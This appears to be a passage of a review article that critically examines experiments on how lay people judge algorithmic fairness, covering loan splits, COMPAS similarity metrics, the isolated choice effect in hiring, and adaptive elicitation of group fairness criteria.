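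Two further studies, each with 1,800 people, added the applicants' race and then their gender. When the difference in repayment rates was large, participants rated giving everything to the better applicant above an equal split if he was black, but not if he was white. When the rates were 70% and 40%, they rated an equal split above giving everything to the better applicant if he was white, but not if he was black. The gender study found the same pattern, with participants more willing to give everything to a woman than to a man. An earlier version of the paper reported that, regardless of the applicants' race, people preferred the proportional division to giving everything to one applicant. The later version found no such preference when the better applicant was black and the difference in repayment rates was large.

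Saxena and colleagues interpret the effects of race and gender as support for affirmative action. These effects do not suggest support for demographic parity, because someone who wanted black and white borrowers to receive equal amounts from this officer would favour the equal split whichever man had the better record. Participants instead cared about which group would gain from an unequal split. The result may not carry over to bail, because the loan money could be divided, whereas a judge either releases a defendant or does not.

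### Learning whom people consider similar

Individual fairness, the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment, is of little use without a way to measure similarity. Several researchers have tried to learn such a measure from human answers. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited people who said they had served on a jury, and kept 20 after quality checks. Each participant rated how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend, said whether the defendant should get bail, and reported their confidence in that decision.

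The researchers then looked for a distance between defendants that would put people with similar risk ratings close together. They used a Mahalanobis distance, which has the form

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′),

where x and x′ list the features of two defendants and the matrix M sets how much each difference matters, alone and in combination with others. If M gives heavy weight to prior offences and none to sex, two defendants who differ only in sex are at distance zero. The researchers fitted M on 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60. Compared with an ordinary unweighted distance, the learned distances were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from those of similar defendants. They were clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had the rating closer to a third defendant's.

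Wang and colleagues assume that people's judgments "encode the fairness metric they adhere to". The questions give little support for this assumption. A juror may think that a 19-year-old with no record and a 40-year-old with several convictions are equally likely to reoffend but deserve different treatment. The juror's equal risk ratings would still place the two people close together.

The bail decisions are closer to a moral judgment. On average, jurors granted bail to 97% of the defendants they thought unlikely to reoffend, 43% of those they thought likely to, and 19% of those they thought extremely likely to. Individual jurors' rates for the last group ranged from 0% to 76.5%, which suggests that they disagreed widely about how much risk justifies detention. But the researchers added ten cents to a juror's bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, and subtracted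 ten cents for each that didn't. A juror who wanted the largest bonus would have granted bail whenever she thought the risk was below 50%, no matter how bad she thought it was to detain a harmless person.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) asked participants directly how pairs of defendants should be treated. For each pair, a participant could require the same outcome for both, require that one do at least as well as the other, or impose no constraint. An algorithm then looked for the most accurate classifier that respected the answers within two limits. The first, γ, is how far a person's chance of a good outcome may fall short before it counts as a violation. Suppose a participant thinks defendant A should do at least as well as defendant B, but the classifier gives A a 50% chance of a good outcome and B an 80% chance. The shortfall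 is 30 points, so if γ is 10 points, the excess is 20 points. The second limit caps the average excess across all pairs.

The researchers deliberately left out absolute verdicts. They illustrate why with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who said that police at a protest had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. On this view, judging fairness requires comparing two people rather than group rates.

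Jung and colleagues did not have people vote on demographic parity or equalized odds because they wanted participants to answer freely, and because they believe that people often cannot state their idea of fairness but can recognise particular cases of it. The constraints that 43 participants gave varied widely, as did the extent to which they conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the constraints.

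These constraints don't determine a group criterion. A classifier that gives everyone the same outcome satisfies any set of them, as well as demographic parity and equalized odds. A more accurate classifier can satisfy the same constraints even if its rates differ between groups. The algorithm can also enforce a group criterion alongside the participants' answers, but the researcher has to choose the criterion.

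Shah asks separately which people are similar and how differently a system may treat them. In the first study, ten annotators judged similarity in 500 pairs of African-American defendants and ten did so in 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, using profiles that omitted race. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority answers for each population. In the second study, 30 black and 30 white respondents each saw 200 pairs that were similar by the fitted distance and said whether the gap between the two defendants' risk scores was acceptable.

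The typical respondent's acceptance fell to 50% at a gap of 3.9 percentage points in the black panel and 6.3 in the white panel. This difference might be due to chance. Even a clearer difference would have been hard to interpret, because each panel judged pairs from a different population of defendants.

Shah says such standards imply little about groups. If annotators compare people only within each community, a system can give everyone in one community a score of zero and everyone in the other a score of one without violating any constraint. Shah therefore concludes that guaranteeing demographic parity requires additional comparisons and assumptions.

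Another of Shah's experiments shows even more clearly that the same group rates can occur with frequent violations of the tolerances for pairs or with none. It used the tolerances from the survey but a slightly different set of features to measure similarity. Shah took a trained predictor and moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5, so a score of 0.7 became 0.52 and a score of 0.4 became 0.49. Violations fell from 22% to zero. No score crossed 0.5, so every yes-or-no decision stayed the same, as did every false positive rate, false negative rate, predictive value and share of people flagged.

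### Fitting a formula to judgments of desert

In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari make the most direct attempt to get from judgments about individuals to a group criterion. They start from an idea in economics called equality of opportunity, which divides the facts about a person into two kinds. Desert (d) covers whatever can justify unequal outcomes, and circumstance (c) covers what cannot. Utility (u) is how much a person gains or loses from the decision. A policy provides equality of opportunity if

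F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

for every level of desert d and every pair of circumstances c and c′, where F is the distribution of utility. In other words, equally deserving people should have the same spread of gains and losses, whatever their circumstances.

Familiar criteria follow from particular choices of d, c and u. Suppose circumstance is race, utility is the prediction a defendant receives, and desert is whether the defendant reoffends. The formula then requires the mix of predictions to be the same in each racial group among people who reoffend, and also among those who don't. This is equalized odds. If everyone instead has the same desert, the formula requires the same mix of predictions for each group as a whole, which is demographic parity. Choosing a criterion then means deciding what people deserve, what they gain, and which facts about them should not count.

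Each participant answered 55 questions about a hypothetical criminal risk tool. Some asked whether a feature, such as race or age, could justify unequal outcomes. Others presented two defendants and asked which one more deserved leniency, or which would benefit more from the decision each had received. To estimate desert, the researchers assumed that a participant picks the first defendant with probability

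Φ(δ · [x₁ − x₂, y₁ − y₂]),

where x₁ and x₂ are the defendants' features, y₁ and y₂ record whether they reoffended, δ holds the weights to be estimated, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the weighted difference is zero, the participant is equally likely to pick either defendant. If it is one, she picks the first 84% of the time. The researchers estimated perceived benefit in a similar way, adding the tool's prediction to the list of features.

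In this small experiment, participants' judgments of desert and benefit depended on race, gender, age and criminal history as well as on the prediction and the actual outcome. That counts against equalized odds within this family, because under equalized odds all defendants who don't reoffend are equally deserving. If people think a young first offender deserves more leniency than an older man with a long record, even when neither will reoffend, the relevant comparison is between groups of people who are also alike in age and criminal history.

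But the researchers supplied the requirement of equality, which is that equally deserving people in different circumstances should have the same distribution of utility. Participants said only who deserved leniency and had no chance to reject this requirement. If a participant thought that each defendant should get what he deserves, and had no view about distributions across groups, the researchers would still fit a group formula to her answers. That formula might predict her later choices between defendants, but it would not be evidence that she endorses the principle built into it.

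The researchers also assume that features add up linearly, so a third conviction reduces desert by the same amount for a 19-year-old as for a 50-year-old. They present the experiment as an illustration and do not recommend settling moral questions by averaging the opinions of online workers.

### Traits and reasons that change verdicts

Other studies use individual cases to find out what people care about, without trying to derive a group criterion. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, ran a conjoint study, which randomly varies many features at once to measure the effect of each. In each of ten questions, 747 online workers in the United States chose which of two imaginary people should get or keep a service. Each person was described by eight attributes: race, age, criminal history, health, occupation, children, upbringing and political affiliation. Depending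 on the version, the service was housing, tuition assistance, a life-saving Covid treatment or device, or relief from mild pain.

Age, criminal history and having children affected choices most consistently. People favoured parents and those without a violent record for every service. The effect of age depended on the service. Respondents gave tuition assistance to 70-year-olds only about 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if age made no difference. They also tended to choose younger people for life-saving treatment, but favoured older people for housing and pain relief. Democrats and Republicans each favoured members of their own party.

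Respondents mostly ignored a person's stated race, although they gave black people tuition assistance slightly more often. Saxena and colleagues found larger effects of race, but their participants knew only each applicant's gender, race and repayment rate, so race may have stood out more to them than to respondents who saw eight attributes.

Hannan and colleagues point out that criminal history, one of the strongest influences on respondents' preferences, is linked to racial inequality in the American justice system. A housing office that followed these preferences could therefore ignore race and still house a smaller share of any group with more criminal convictions. It is unknown whether the respondents would accept that result, because they never saw the totals for each group.

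The experiment also varied the wording of the question. Some respondents chose the outcome that was "most fair", while others chose who should get the service. The wording made a statistically significant difference for tuition assistance, but not for the other three services. When people call a choice between two individuals fair, they may often mean little more than that the right person was chosen.

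The same outcome can also seem more or less fair depending on the reason for it. In *When Is Discrimination Unfair?*, Kuhn and Osaki (2022) showed 642 online workers stories in which an employer chose between two equally qualified applicants, one black and one white, and rejected one because of race. In some stories the employer disliked dealing with people of that race, or his customers did. In others he relied on a neighbour's complaints about employees of that race, or on reliable statistics from a large network of local businesses. Respondents rated each decision from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

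On average, respondents rated decisions based on dislike about the same as decisions based on beliefs about job performance. The quality of the justification mattered much more. Respondents rated decisions based on the employer's own dislike or the neighbour's complaints 0.925 points lower than those based on customers' wishes or reliable statistics. They also rated discrimination against black applicants about half a point lower than discrimination against white applicants. This second gap appeared among moderates and liberals but not among conservatives.

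No group fairness criterion can reproduce the effect of the employer's reasons. Respondents' ratings differed by nearly a full point between an employer who rejected a black applicant because of a neighbour's gossip and one who rejected him because of reliable statistics. Both employers hired the same person, so any table of who was hired and who was rejected would be identical for both, as would every rate calculated from it.

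Each respondent rated two stories and then two more, and in two-thirds of cases the race of the rejected applicant changed between the pairs. Ratings in the second pair also depended on the rejected applicant's race in the first, but the order in which respondents saw the employer's reasons had no such effect. Kuhn and Osaki suggest that many moderates and liberals wanted both to judge anti-black discrimination more harshly and to apply the same rules to both races, and noticed the conflict only after seeing rejected applicants of both races. A person's rating of one case may therefore reflect a comparison with an earlier one.

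### How the choice of annotators affects a classifier

When developers use case judgments to train a system, it matters whose judgments they collect. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied this in content moderation. They showed 1,000 online workers pairs of often toxic comments that had much the same meaning but mentioned different groups, such as two religions. For each pair, workers said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Each worker judged 20 pairs from a set of 1,500 that the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

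Answers varied with age, politics and education. For example, people whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds of accepting different treatment of the two comments than people with a bachelor's degree. Workers were also more likely to want the same treatment for both comments when the pair differed in the gender mentioned than when it differed in the race mentioned.

The researchers then trained separate classifiers on labels from different groups of annotators and tested them on a common set. Accuracy, adjusted so that both possible answers counted equally, was 64.2% for the classifier trained on white annotators' labels and 58.3% for the one trained on everyone else's. Classifiers also differed significantly when the researchers divided annotators by gender or age. But a classifier trained on one group's labels was not generally the best at predicting that group's answers,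 so the differences do not show that each group has a distinct idea of fairness that a classifier can learn. Some of the differences may reflect how many labels each group supplied.

For this part of the study, the labels were workers' guesses about what the "average American" would say, because most of the older data needed for training contained no personal opinions. The classifiers therefore learned to predict workers' beliefs about public opinion. These guesses often matched the workers' own views, 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ workers and 90% among workers over 67.

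Case judgments are good evidence when researchers draw conclusions about the same thing they asked participants. Hannan and colleagues asked who should get housing and learned which traits influenced the choice. Yaghini and colleagues asked who deserved leniency and estimated what people think makes someone deserving. Shah asked which defendants were similar and how large a difference in their scores was acceptable. A designer can use these answers to decide which facts a system should consider and which people it should treat alike, but none of the researchers asked participants to weigh one group's rate against another's.

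## Experiments comparing one choice at a time with several at once

People can judge one person without considering anyone else, but their separate decisions might still produce the group they would choose all at once. Psychologists have tested this mainly with hiring decisions, where some participants choose one person and others choose several at once from the same candidates.

The idea for these experiments comes from research on shopping. *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1990 experiment in which students chose snacks for three weekly meetings. Students who chose one snack each week were more likely to pick the same one every time than students who chose all three at the start. Shoppers may vary their choices because they expect to tire of a snack, but this explanation doesn't apply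 to hiring, where each post goes to a different person. Chang and colleagues proposed that people who choose a single person think less about diversity, because only a group can be diverse. They predicted that people choosing one member of a group would be less likely to pick someone whose gender would make it more diverse than people choosing several members at once, and they called this the "isolated choice effect".

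### Filling one post or five

Chang and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 3,509 online workers. In the first, 500 people imagined hiring for a technology company with five vacancies. Some filled all five, while others filled only one. Four of the vacancies had two male candidates and one female candidate, who had more experience than one of the men and less than the other. The fifth had three male candidates, to disguise the purpose of the study. Women were 7.4% of the hires made by people filling one vacancy and 18.0% of those made by people filling all five.

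Another experiment tested more directly whether single choices, taken together, match choices made as a set. Researchers asked 598 people to mentally rank 25 authors for a high school English course. Some people named their top five, and others named only the author at one randomly chosen rank from first to fifth. If the format had no effect on the rankings, both groups would have named women equally often. Women were 24.0% of the authors named singly and 29.5% of those named in fives. The evidence for this gap is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 10.8 percentage points.

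People who fill five posts make more decisions than people who fill one, so fatigue might have affected their choices. *Online Supplement for “The Isolated Choice Effect”* describes a replication in which people hiring one person also made four unrelated choices, for example between pens, and the gap remained. In another replication, the researchers swapped the candidates' genders so that men were scarce, and people choosing in sets then hired more men.

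| What participants chose | Share chosen singly | Share chosen in sets |
|---|---|---|
| Women for technology jobs | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| The same, with equal numbers of decisions | 11.7% | 21.1% |
| Men for technology jobs, genders swapped | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| Women authors for a course | 24.0% | 29.5% |
| A woman to lead a team in a business competition | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Women as conference speakers | 32.2% | 45.8% |

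The last two choices had real consequences. The researchers held the competition and paid participants a dollar if the team they had helped choose won. They also told participants that they would invite the speakers recommended most often.

To test whether attention to diversity explains the effect, Chang and colleagues asked 502 people how much they had considered diversity when hiring. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.32 among people who made one hire and 4.03 among those who made several. Adjusting for these answers reduced the gap in hiring women from 6.1 to 2.0 percentage points. But participants answered after they had hired, so having just picked a woman may have made them more likely to say they had considered diversity.

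The researchers therefore also changed what participants knew before they chose. In one experiment, some participants read that "The company strongly values diversity". In another, reported in the supplement, participants learned what share of the company's employees were women.

| What participants were told | Women hired singly | Women hired in sets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about diversity | 15.0% | 25.3% |
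| The company values diversity | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| 48% of employees are women | 15.7% | 30.5% |
| 19% of employees are women | 33.3% | 29.2% |

The statement about values eliminated the gap, but participants also learned from it what their employer wanted. Telling people that the company's workforce was 19% female gave them no instruction, but it was enough to make those hiring one person choose women about as often as those hiring a set. A choice about one person can therefore reflect the make-up of a group if the chooser knows it. People hiring in sets chose women about 30% of the time whether the company's workforce was 19% or 48% female, so they seem to have considered the diversity of the new team but not of the company it would join.

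### Diversity is not demographic parity

A team's diversity depends only on who is on it, whereas demographic parity depends on the share chosen from each group of candidates. In the first experiment, four women and 11 men were candidates for five posts. Demographic parity would mean choosing a third of each group, which would put 1.3 women on the team on average. A team of two women and three men is more diverse, but it includes 50% of the women and 27% of the men.

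Choosing in sets can even move people away from demographic parity. In the conference experiment, each analysed decision was between one woman and two men. People choosing one speaker picked the woman 32.2% of the time, so each man had on average a 33.9% chance, which is almost exact parity. People choosing in sets picked the woman 45.8% of the time, so each man had on average a 27.1% chance. An analyst who assumed that people endorse whichever criterion their choices satisfy would conclude that those choosing one speaker support demographic parity, although according to Chang and colleagues they think less about the group than those choosing in sets.

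Participants were also choosing whom to hire, not rating fairness, and those in the business competition had a dollar at stake. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may want diversity because they think it improves a team's performance, because they consider it a moral obligation, or because they don't want to look prejudiced. The experiments do not separate these motives, and only the moral one could amount to a view about fairness. The results also don't show what people think about error rates or predictive parity, which depend on how well each candidate would have done the job.

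### Race and age

Luo, Zhou and Song (2022), in *The isolated choice effect*, extended the research to race in eight experiments. Their abstract gives 2,792 participants, but the eight samples add up to 2,972. When participants hired men for a trading company, black candidates received 14.8% of the hires made one at a time and 25.9% of those made in sets. When participants had to dismiss people instead, 10.3% of those chosen one at a time were black, compared with 21.8% of those chosen in sets.

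Choosing in sets therefore helped black applicants but hurt black employees, so a wish to benefit black people cannot explain both results. A preference for varied sets can explain both. A wish to choose people of each race at equal rates can too, because a third of those considered were black, and in both cases the black share of those chosen was closer to a third when participants chose in sets than when they chose one at a time.

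In four of the experiments, each person in the isolated condition made three choices, three days apart, so their combined choices can be compared with the three that someone else made at once. In the first of these experiments, 204 people in China chose among applicants for research posts, two-fifths of whom were black. Black applicants were 31.0% of those chosen one at a time and 45.1% of those chosen together. The other three experiments had similar results.

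This is the closest test of whether one person's separate choices, taken together, match the choice they would make all at once, but it has serious weaknesses. In the two hiring versions, participants were told to guess who would reach the final interview, which is a forecast. The published statistics are also inconsistent, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. In the trading company experiment, the hiring percentages differ by 11.1 points, but the regression estimates a difference of 27.8.

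The results for age were different. *Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* (Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli, 2023) reports five preregistered experiments in which 4,096 people in the United Kingdom made hiring choices for a similar technology company. The older candidates were men in their sixties or early seventies, and most of their rivals were in their twenties. In the first experiment, older men made up 6.6% of hires chosen one at a time and 11.8% of those chosen in sets. There was no reliable difference in the next three experiments or in an analysis that pooled all five.

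The researchers suspected that a black candidate for one of the other vacancies might have satisfied participants' wish for a diverse team. In the fourth experiment they replaced him with a white man, and choosing in sets still had no effect on the ages of the candidates chosen. Participants were strongly biased against older candidates throughout. In the second experiment, when an older man and a younger one had the same experience, participants chose the older man 28% of the time and the younger one 66%.

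In the fifth experiment, one vacancy had a young woman among the candidates. Participants chose her 57% of the time when hiring one person at a time and 69% when hiring in sets. Among those who read no statement about diversity, choosing in sets raised the share of older men only from 16% to 19%. Seeing a whole team seems to make people more concerned about some differences between people but not others. Someone who believed in equal selection rates as a general principle would have as much reason to apply it to age as to gender.

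### Equality in whatever one can adjust

These experiments compare people who made one choice at a time with different people who made several at once. Exley and Kessler (2020), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, instead had the same people make equivalent decisions in two forms. Their several experiments on how people divide money between others had more than 3,300 participants in total. In the main one, 400 online workers decided how to take 80 cents away from two other people, who held small tokens worth one cent and large tokens worth two. Participants could take 40 cents from each person, or 60 from one and 20 from the other. They faced each starting allocation of tokens twice, once taking only small tokens and once taking only large ones.

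In one case, the first person had 140 small and 70 large tokens, and the second had 100 small and 90 large. Both holdings were worth $2.80, so taking 40 cents from each would keep them equal. But a participant taking small tokens could instead take 60 from the first person and 20 from the second, so that each had 80 small tokens left. The first person would then have $2.20 in total and the second $2.60. Equalising the large tokens instead would leave the first with $2.60 and the second with $2.20. Equalising only the type of token being taken therefore favours a different person depending on the type.

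In cases like this, participants equalised the tokens they were handling, rather than the totals, 28% to 29% of the time. The figure was 47% to 48% when equalising the tokens also meant taking the same amount from each person. The pattern persisted among people who had first shown that they could work out what the tokens were worth.

Exley and Kessler call this narrow equity and point out that it need not be a preference. Nobody has a reason to care about equality in small tokens as such, so people may just be simplifying the decision by focusing on what they can change. The experiment had no social groups, and tokens, unlike job candidates, are interchangeable. But it shows that a person can sincerely apply a principle of equality and still give conflicting answers, because what she tries to equalise depends on the question. The people who built a diverse team of five without regard to the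 company's other employees may have been doing something similar.

### A hidden preference or two standards

The hiring experiments can be read as evidence that people have a stable view of what a group should look like, but that their single choices don't reflect it because they aren't thinking about the group. The experiment in which participants learned the company's share of women fits this reading well. People hiring one person at a time chose women twice as often when they learned that women were scarce, but the information made no difference to people hiring in sets, who apparently had diversity in mind already.

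Telling participants that the company values diversity raised the share of women from 25.3% to 37.1% even among people who chose the whole team. This fits less well with the idea that their earlier choices expressed a settled view, because a reminder should then have changed little. However, participants may have been deferring to their employer. The results on age also mean that any such view would have to cover gender and perhaps race but not age.

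Alternatively, people may hold different standards for individuals and for groups. In *Microjustice and macrojustice* (1981), Brickman and colleagues argued that people judge the fairness of rewards to individual recipients (microjustice) and the fairness of the overall distribution in a society (macrojustice) by different criteria. A society could therefore reward every individual fairly and still have an unfair distribution. For example, someone may think that every surgeon and every cleaner earns what the work is worth, but that the gap between rich and poor is too wide. In *Appeals to Justice in the Environmental Debate* (1994), Clayton suggests that environmental disputes generally set justice for the individual against justice for a larger group.

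In hiring, this would mean that a manager can believe both that the most experienced candidate deserved each job and that the resulting team of five men is unfair. Her single choices would express the first belief and her choice of a team the second, so a difference between them would not show that either was mistaken. The experiments count against a simple form of this view, in which people always apply the standard for individuals when they choose one person. People who knew that women were scarce were still choosing one person, yet their choices were much like those of people filling several posts. A defender of the view could answer that, knowing this, they treated the task as a decision about the company.

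To decide between the two readings, a researcher would need to have the same person choose both one hire at a time and a whole team at once, show her the discrepancy and ask which choices she would change. None of the hiring experiments did this. If she revised her single choices to match the team, that would suggest the single choices had not reflected her view. If she stood by both, she would hold one standard for single hires and another for teams. Either way, a researcher could not work out which team she would choose by combining her single choices.

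## Inferring a criterion from small sets of displayed outcomes

A researcher can ask people to judge a whole set of decisions instead of trying to combine their verdicts on one person at a time. Srivastava and colleagues did this in the main attempt to match individual people with group fairness criteria. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Participants compared up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms, each shown with its results for ten people. For each pair, they said which algorithm was more discriminatory and explained why in a text box.

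In their preregistration, the researchers predicted that most answers about crime would fit equal false positive or false negative rates, because of the publicity about COMPAS. For cancer, they predicted accuracy parity, because medical research done mostly on white men may be reliable only for white men. Instead, demographic parity fitted most people's answers in both scenarios.

### From answers to probabilities

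The researchers' model of how a supporter of a criterion would answer starts from how badly each algorithm violates it. Let b be the rate that the criterion requires to be equal, such as the share of a group that the algorithm flags. With n groups, whose rates average μ, the generalized entropy index (a measure of inequality) is

E = (1/2n) × Σ [(b/μ)² − 1],

where the sum runs over the groups. It is zero when all groups have the same rate. With two groups it reduces to

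E = ½ × [(b₁ − b₂)/(b₁ + b₂)]²,

so only the ratio between the rates matters. Flagging 60% of one group and 20% of the other counts as no more unequal than flagging 6% and 2%.

The model then assumes that a supporter of the criterion will call Algorithm 1 more discriminatory with probability

e^E₁ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂),

a formula known as softmax. If both algorithms violate the criterion equally, the supporter is equally likely to choose either. The larger the difference between the violations, the more predictable the answer becomes, although the formula always leaves some room for mistakes.

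For example, suppose a display shows five people in group A, three of whom reoffend, and five in group B, two of whom reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags all three reoffenders and one non-reoffender in A, but only one of the two reoffenders in B. Algorithm 2 misses one reoffender and flags one non-reoffender in A, but makes no mistakes in B. Each algorithm makes two mistakes in total. The four rows below correspond to the four candidate criteria: demographic parity, accuracy parity, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates.

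| | Algorithm 1 (A, B) | Algorithm 2 (A, B) | Index for each algorithm | Chance that a supporter chooses Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 80%, 20% | 60%, 40% | 0.18, 0.02 | 54% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20%, 20% | 40%, 0% | 0, 0.50 | 38% |
| False negative rate | 0%, 50% | 33%, 0% | 0.50, 0.50 | 50% |
| False discovery rate | 25%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 0.50, 0.50 | 50% |

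Each of the four criteria starts with a probability of 25%. If a participant calls Algorithm 1 more discriminatory, Bayes' rule raises the probability of demographic parity to 28%, lowers that of accuracy parity to 20%, and raises the other two to 26% each.

One answer therefore says little, but consistent answers add up. Suppose demographic parity predicts each of a participant's answers with a probability of 0.8, and its three rivals predict them with a probability of 0.5. After one answer, the probability of demographic parity is

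0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 35%.

After six it is

0.25 × 0.8⁶ / (0.25 × 0.8⁶ + 0.75 × 0.5⁶) = 85%.

A participant counted as matched with a criterion when its probability was above 80%, so six consistent answers would be enough. A seventh answer that went the other way would lower the probability to 69%. But this calculation uses a value of 0.8, which is close to the highest the published formula can give. The maximum is about 0.82 with four groups, such as black women, white women, black men and white men, and about 0.62 with two. At 0.62, a match would take 12 consistent answers.

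### Choosing the next question

There were 9,262 possible questions, and many of them would hardly distinguish between the criteria. The researchers selected questions with a method from Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. After each answer, the program calculates the following score for every remaining question:

Σ P(answer) × Σ P(criterion | answer)² − Σ P(criterion)².

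The sum of the criteria's squared probabilities is 0.25 when four criteria are equally likely and 1 when one of them is certain. A question's score is the expected increase in this sum, and the program selects the question with the highest score. If all four criteria predict the same answer with the same probability, the score is zero. Suppose instead that the four criteria start out equally likely, and two predict Algorithm 1 with a probability of 0.8 while the other two predict it with a probability of 0.2. Either answer then leaves two criteria at 40% and two at 10%, so the score is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09.

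Golovin and colleagues developed the method because a standard way of choosing questions can perform very badly when answers are noisy. They first used it to classify people by the economic theory that best described their financial decisions. Srivastava and colleagues used a faster approximation. When they simulated participants who followed one of the four criteria, they could identify the criterion with about 20 adaptive questions, compared with at least 600 chosen at random. The simulated participants answered exactly as the softmax model assumes, so this test shows the method is efficient if the model is right.

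### Matches with and without demographic parity

The researchers later repeated the experiment with 50 people for each scenario. They removed demographic parity from the candidate criteria and added equal false positive rates and equal false omission rates (the share of unflagged people for whom the outcome occurs). The table shows the share of participants matched with each criterion, except for equal false omission rates, which matched nobody.

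| | Crime | Cancer | Crime, no demographic parity | Cancer, no demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | Not a candidate | Not a candidate |
| Accuracy parity | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal false positive rates | Not a candidate | Not a candidate | 32% | 18% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
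| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

The original candidate criteria did not include equal false positive rates, so the main experiment tested only part of the prediction about crime. In the later version, equal false positive and false negative rates together matched exactly half of the participants in the crime scenario.

Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, race, age, education or politics. In the crime scenario, the procedure matched 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives with demographic parity. But only 19% of participants were conservative, so the comparison would probably have missed a moderate difference.

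*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) uses demographic parity to measure the fairness of people's decisions, partly because earlier studies like these had found that it captures lay perceptions better than competing criteria. Yet when Harrison and colleagues asked people directly about group rates, respondents leaned towards equalising an error rate.

### Accuracy against equality

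The third registered prediction was that people would care more about accuracy relative to equality when the stakes were higher. The researchers tested this with a survey that gave the accuracy of three algorithms for women and for men and asked which algorithm was morally more desirable.

| | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Algorithm 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
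| Algorithm 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

As hypothesized, participants gave more weight to accuracy when an algorithm would predict skin cancer than when it would predict the severity of flu symptoms. They also gave accuracy more weight when predictions would determine prison time than when they would determine bail amounts. However, the scenarios in each pair differed in what the algorithm predicted as well as in the stakes. For example, the prison algorithm predicted future crime, whereas the bail algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss a court hearing.

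The options also limit the survey to an unusual kind of equality. Moving from Algorithm 1 to Algorithm 2 raises accuracy by one percentage point for women and lowers it by seven for men. Moving from Algorithm 2 to Algorithm 3 makes predictions worse for both. Someone might reject Algorithm 3 because it helps nobody, but still be willing to give up a good deal of accuracy for a system that served women better.

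The survey matters for the main experiment because survey participants could weigh equality against something else. In the main experiment, both algorithms were always equally accurate, so participants could avoid the one that seemed more discriminatory without giving up accuracy. A participant could object to unequal flagging rates and still prefer a more accurate system with unequal rates. Her answers would match demographic parity even though she wouldn't accept it as a requirement.

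### Conviction or convenience

Demographic parity is also the easiest of the candidates to check by eye. A participant only has to count how many people each algorithm flags in each group. To compare false negative rates, she must find the people who reoffended, count how many of them each algorithm missed, and compare fractions with different denominators. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) began with demographic parity because its researchers believed it was the simplest definition. Someone who believes in equal false negative rates might still count flags, especially when answering 20 similar questions.

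The small display makes error rates hard to interpret as well as to calculate. In the example above, group B's false negative rate of 50% comes from one missed reoffender out of two. If Algorithm 1 had flagged that person, the gap in false negative rates would have disappeared. Dividing ten people by both race and gender leaves an average of 2.5 in each group, and a group with no reoffenders has no false negative rate. Someone who wants a court system to have equal false negative rates over thousands of defendants could reasonably attach little importance to one mistake.

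The inequality index, by contrast, takes its maximum value of 0.5 whenever one of two groups has a rate of zero and the other does not, however small the other rate is. Both algorithms in the example therefore score 0.5 on false negative rates, although the gap between groups is 50 percentage points for one and 33 for the other. The model predicts that a supporter of equal false negative rates would choose between them at random, but she might well object more to the larger gap.

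Even the choice between counting errors and counting correct predictions affects the result. If 20% of predictions are wrong in one group and none in the other, the index is 0.5 when calculated from the error rates but 0.006 when calculated from the rates of correct predictions, 80% and 100%. Accuracy parity is the same requirement under both measures, but the model would predict very different behaviour from people who endorse it. Srivastava and colleagues counted errors. They describe their assumptions about how people respond as one reasonable choice and acknowledge that many others were possible.

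Errors in the model can distort the results more when the questions are adaptive. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) explains that adaptive methods use the model both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) finds that a wrong model can bias the results, but that the bias is smaller when the model allows for noisier answers. The softmax model has this advantage because it never treats anyone as very consistent. However, it also treats each answer as independent evidence about the participant's criterion. If a participant counts flags throughout to save effort, all 20 answers will be skewed in the same direction, and the procedure will assign a high probability to her endorsing demographic parity.

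When simulated participants answered at random, the procedure did not tend to match them with demographic parity, so careless clicking is an unlikely explanation for the result. The simulation doesn't test for flag counting, because that is a consistent strategy.

The written explanations are more informative. One participant matched with demographic parity wrote, "It expected only black females to reoffend." Another, matched with accuracy parity, objected that an algorithm "made more correct decisions for white people". A third, whom the procedure could not match, gave explanations that shifted between false negatives and accuracy. These examples suggest that the procedure often detected what people were looking at, but they are weaker evidence of what people thought a fair system must achieve. The first participant, for example, may have wanted equal flagging rates, or may have objected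 to an algorithm that seemed to rely on a stereotype.

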